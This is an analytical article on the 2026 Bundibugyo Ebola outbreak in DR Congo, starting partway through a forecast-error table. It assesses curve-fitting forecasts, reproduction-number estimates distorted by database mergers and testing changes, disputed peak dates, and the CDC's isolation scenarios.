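| 3 July | 11 | 1,820 | −12.2% | −46% | −4% |
| 8 July | 6 | 1,956 | −5.7% | −42% | +2% |

The falling error in the total is only weak evidence that the forecasts improved, because the horizon shrank from 22 days to 6 and clinics had already reported 1,792 of the 2,073 cases by 8 July. A forecast of no new cases after that date would have put the total only 14% too low. The error in new cases fell much less, and even the last refit missed two-fifths of them.

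The four errors in the same direction are limited evidence, because all four forecasts were for 14 July and an unusually high count that day would have made every one look too low. The forecast for that day rose at every refit, from 1,514 to 1,956, which is stronger evidence because a good forecast shouldn't be revised in a predictable direction. The Gompertz curve also did worse than the level-cases forecast from every origin, which suggests that its built-in slowdown was the problem.

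The refits mainly showed that the Gompertz curve was the wrong model. Its errors don't show that transmission increased in June or early July, because a renewal model with a constant R of about 1.3 would have predicted the continued growth that the curve missed.

The projection from 14 July was even less accurate. It gave a total of 3,031 cases after one month, but 4,566 had been reported by 13 August. It predicted 958 new cases, and there were about 2,500. If daily cases had kept growing as they had since mid-June, without the late-July surge, the total would have reached roughly 4,100 to 4,300. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the assumed slowdown, and the rest came from the surge.

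The longer projections were too low. The curve's forecast for January 2027 was 3,942 cases, which the outbreak had already exceeded when the preprint appeared. By 22 August, the total had passed the top of the 95% interval, 4,668. A Bayesian version of the same curve gave an interval of 1,948 to 2,839 for January, which the outbreak exceeded in July. As with other fits to cumulative counts, the intervals accounted for uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not for the possibility that the curve was wrong.

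The preprint's "insecurity-driven resurgence" scenario came close to the reported number of cases a month later only by coincidence. It gave 4,567 cases, one more than were reported, but the team had produced it by raising both r and K by 30% without making the curve pass through the latest count. The curve therefore starts at about 3,530 cases on 14 July, when the real total was 2,073. The "improved control" scenario starts too low, and its total a month later is 1,525, fewer cases than laboratories had already confirmed.

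### Was there a surge in July?

The Infection Control Today article estimated R_t from the daily increase in the national count, using the method of Cori and colleagues with a 14-day window. No serial interval had been published for Bundibugyo virus, so the article used one from the West African epidemic. R_t stayed between 1.25 and 1.32 from mid-June to mid-July. In the second half of July it averaged 1.68 and peaked at 1.96.

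During the same fortnight, situation report 69, which covers 22 July judging by its number, showed a large jump in cases and deaths. Global.health notes that the jump came mainly from merging harmonised provincial databases, and that the counts for some health zones fell.

The merger probably added roughly 240 old cases or more to the total. Langtree (2026), in *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates*, records 567 cases in epidemiological week 30, in late July, the highest weekly figure up to then. At that rate, the 16 days from 14 to 30 July would have produced about 1,300 cases, but the total rose by 1,532. The estimate would be too high if the last few days of July had many more cases per day than week 30.

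A jump of that size can make the estimate of R rise and later fall, as the laboratory backlog did in the earlier example. Suppose R stays at 1, there are 80 cases a day, and a database merger adds 240 old cases on one day. With a 14-day window and a West African serial interval, the estimate jumps to 1.21. It drops after the extra cases leave the window, reaching 0.88 about 18 days after the merger. Five weeks after the merger, the estimate is still about 4% too low.

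But the merger can't explain the whole surge. Removing 240 cases from the busiest fortnight would lower the peak from 1.96 to about 1.6, still well above the earlier 1.3. Daily reports also averaged between 69 and 94 through August. If the July rise had only been a one-off correction, they should have fallen back to around 50.

The missing reports of 28 and 29 July matter much less. Entering zeros for those two days would make R_t about 14% too low on 29 July, and the next report's total would then make up the difference. The error would be twice as large with a seven-day window, and a daily estimate would be useless.

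*Operational definitions and analytic handling rules* prescribed a more careful way to handle such corrections. When the reported new cases differed from the change in the cumulative total, both figures were to be kept and flagged. An analyst can then run the test on each series and see whether the surge depends on which one is used.

Better testing is harder to account for than a merger. WHO attributed part of the rise in reported cases to improved diagnostics, wider surveillance and cleared backlogs, but warned that real transmission was also driving it. Unlike a merger, expanded testing can keep counts high permanently. It would still affect estimated R_t only temporarily, and the July estimates appear to fit that pattern too.

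Death counts were less help here than usual because they depended on the same laboratories as case counts. Confirmed deaths rose from roughly 25 a day in early July to 49 a day in the second half of the month, doubling at the same time as cases. Deaths usually lag behind cases, but on 31 August half of all positive results came from people who had already died, so many patients entered both counts on the same day. Any change in post-mortem testing would therefore change both counts at once.

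### What happened in August?

Estimates of R_t ranged from 0.90 to 1.12 over the last two weeks of August, averaging 1.00 over the two weeks and 0.92 over the final week. With around 80 cases a day, the Poisson 95% interval for a 14-day estimate is only about ±0.06, so the estimates varied more than Poisson noise alone would explain. Irregular reporting, clusters or a real decline in transmission could be responsible.

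These estimates also describe past transmission. Symptoms begin 2 to 21 days after infection, and cases are reported an average of about five days later, according to Stewart. Most cases reported in late August therefore came from infections in the first half of the month.

The date of the peak was unclear. Infection Control Today put it in late July, with 127 cases a day. On 11 September the Congolese government announced that the peak had come in the third week of August and that the epidemic was under control, according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Épidémie Ebola en RDC* (2026). allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak Slows in Parts of DR Congo but Crisis Remains Severe* (2026) reports that the health minister cited a fall from around 120 daily cases to nearly 80. The cumulative totals are consistent with two peaks. Reported cases averaged 69 a day in early August, 105 a day from 13 to 22 August, and 70 a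 day over the next four days.

International agencies were more cautious. Jean Kaseya, the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, said on 17 September that the data were not enough to confirm a peak, because earlier falls had been followed by new rises. Xinhua's *Peak of DR Congo Ebola outbreak not yet confirmed* (2026) lists the evidence he wanted before confirming one, including a sustained decline in complete and comparable data for each province, health zone and health area.

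The government was right about the peak in reported cases, at least up to early December. The claim that the outbreak was "under control" was much less accurate, since laboratories confirmed another 5,500 cases between 10 September and 2 December.

The national figures also combined different epidemics. In mid-September the virologist Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national biomedical research institute, said Ituri province was past its peak while cases in North Kivu were still rising. Xinhua's *Ebola transmission persists in DR Congo as outbreak trends vary across regions* (2026) quotes a WHO epidemiologist who made the same point and said weekly cases in North Kivu had roughly doubled within weeks. Between 14 July and mid-September, the cumulative total tripled in Ituri but grew more than sevenfold elsewhere in the country.

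As in the earlier example with two districts, the national R_t could hide local growth. If Ituri had 75% of total infectiousness and an R of 0.9, and North Kivu had the other 25% and an R of 1.3, the national value would be 1.0. After four more generations, national cases would be about 20% higher, and most of them would be in North Kivu.

Testing this locally was difficult because the health-zone data also had gaps. The situation reports gave no figures by health zone from 6 to 9 August, and when the figures resumed on 10 August, they included harmonised data. An analyst looking for local changes would have found a jump in many zones that day. Earlier, in report 59, the zones in Ituri added up to 1,706 cases, but the provincial total was 1,772, and Global.health left that report out.

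### Are there estimates by onset date?

Counting cases by the day symptoms began would remove much of the distortion from mergers and backlogs. Imperial College London and the Congolese biomedical research institute had the patient records to do this. According to Stewart, their system estimates the delay from symptoms to report separately for different areas, corrects the recent counts, and re-estimates R and the growth rate as new data arrive. The teams share the results with response partners, but no institution appears to have published a running series of R_t by onset date.

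The closest public equivalent was a continuously updated model from Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. It used suspected and confirmed cases, deaths, and cases exported to Uganda to estimate infections and symptom onsets. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) summarises the results as of 13 June. The model estimated that the basic reproduction number, before any control measures, was between 1.29 and 3.06, and that there had been 3.0 to 10.2 times as many infections as reported cases.

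The range for the reproduction number is too wide to show whether transmission was changing. The second range is more useful because it implies that surveillance detected only about 10% to 33% of infections in June, so the share detected could have doubled or tripled over the summer.

### The autumn plateau

By late October the country was reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week, which an infectious disease specialist quoted by ABC News described as a plateau at a very high level. The plateau lasted into December, with reports averaging 469 a week from 23 September to 14 November and 457 a week from then until 2 December.

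This is the most precise evidence about R_t from the whole outbreak. Comparing those two periods, with an assumed 15-day interval and an allowance for three times the Poisson variance, gives an R of about 0.99 (95% interval roughly 0.94 to 1.04). Any lasting departure from 1 was therefore small, provided that surveillance kept finding the same share of infections.

That condition may not hold. At the end of August, health workers had collected and tested samples from only 72% of suspected cases. If laboratories or sampling teams were working at full capacity, confirmed cases could stay level while infections grew. Fewer than a quarter of new cases in late October were known contacts of earlier patients, so health workers were still detecting most chains of transmission late or not at all. Weekly numbers of samples and the share testing positive would help to check whether the condition holds.

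The national count can stay steady while cases rise in some areas and fall in others. In the example with Ituri and North Kivu, national cases would have been rising within two months if each province's R had stayed fixed. The actual counts fell slightly between early September and late November. If local R values differed that much in September, some must have changed since then, unless detection got worse.

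### The CDC scenarios

In the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) instead simulated outbreaks from the first infection onwards, with a median basic reproduction number of 2.51. They kept the simulations that reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May and continued them to 22 August, varying the share of patients isolated about two days after symptoms began.

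If there had been 50 deaths by 24 May, the chance of at least 20,000 cases was 65% with 20% of patients isolated, 17% with 50% isolated, and 1% with 70% isolated. With 70% isolated, the chance of at least 10,000 cases was 6% if there had been 50 deaths by that date, but 42% if there had been 200.

On 22 August the country had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 confirmed deaths, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). This doesn't show that the projection of 20,000 was wrong, because the projection counted all infections, not just confirmed cases, and assumed that only 20% of patients were isolated and nothing else changed. The true total was already above 10,000 if laboratories had confirmed half of all infections, and above 20,000 if they had confirmed a quarter.

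Confirmed deaths are a better check on the optimistic scenarios, because the true number was probably at least as high. In the scenario with 70% isolation and 50 deaths by 24 May, 90% of simulations stayed below 2,000 deaths. The real outbreak passed that level, so isolation was probably lower or the outbreak was already larger in May. WHO reported that even in late autumn, 452 of 720 deaths over three weeks happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that fewer than 70% of patients were being isolated within two days.

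The scenarios provide little evidence of when transmission changed. In the 50% scenario, R would fall from 2.51 to roughly 1.3, close to the estimates for June and early July. But people avoiding contact with the sick would also lower R, and the model did not include that. ECDC also noted that 2.51 was high compared with an estimate of 1.37 for a 2012 outbreak of the same virus. If R started lower, less isolation would be needed to bring it down to 1.3.

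### Which shifts does the evidence support?

The evidence doesn't support a slowdown in transmission between mid-June and mid-July, because daily cases were growing while the cumulative doubling time lengthened. These data can't show whether transmission slowed in May and early June, because testing expanded so quickly from such a low level that confirmed cases are a very poor measure of how fast the virus was spreading.

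In late July, reported cases clearly rose to a higher level and stayed there. It is uncertain whether R_t also rose. If detection increased by 50% within one generation, an R of 1.3 would temporarily look like 1.95, almost exactly the published peak of 1.96. Because of the database merger, even a smaller increase in detection could have produced that peak. A real surge in transmission is plausible, but the published estimate is not good evidence of how large it was.

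The best-supported change is a fall in R_t from about 1.3 in early summer to about 1 by September. If R_t had stayed at 1.3, reported cases could have levelled off only if the share of infections detected had fallen by about three-quarters between early September and late November. Overloaded laboratories might explain some decline in detection, but one that large is unlikely while the response was expanding.

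Instead of falling, R could have been close to 1 since June, with better detection causing all of the earlier growth in reported cases. Daily reports roughly doubled between mid-June and the autumn, and the Epiforecasts estimates are consistent with detection having doubled too. A real fall seems more likely, because WHO considered continued transmission a cause of the rise and North Kivu's treatment centres had 316 patients for 220 beds in mid-September. More testing alone would not normally fill treatment centres so far beyond capacity. To determine the size and date of the fall, analysts would need case counts by onset date for each province and the number of people tested each week.
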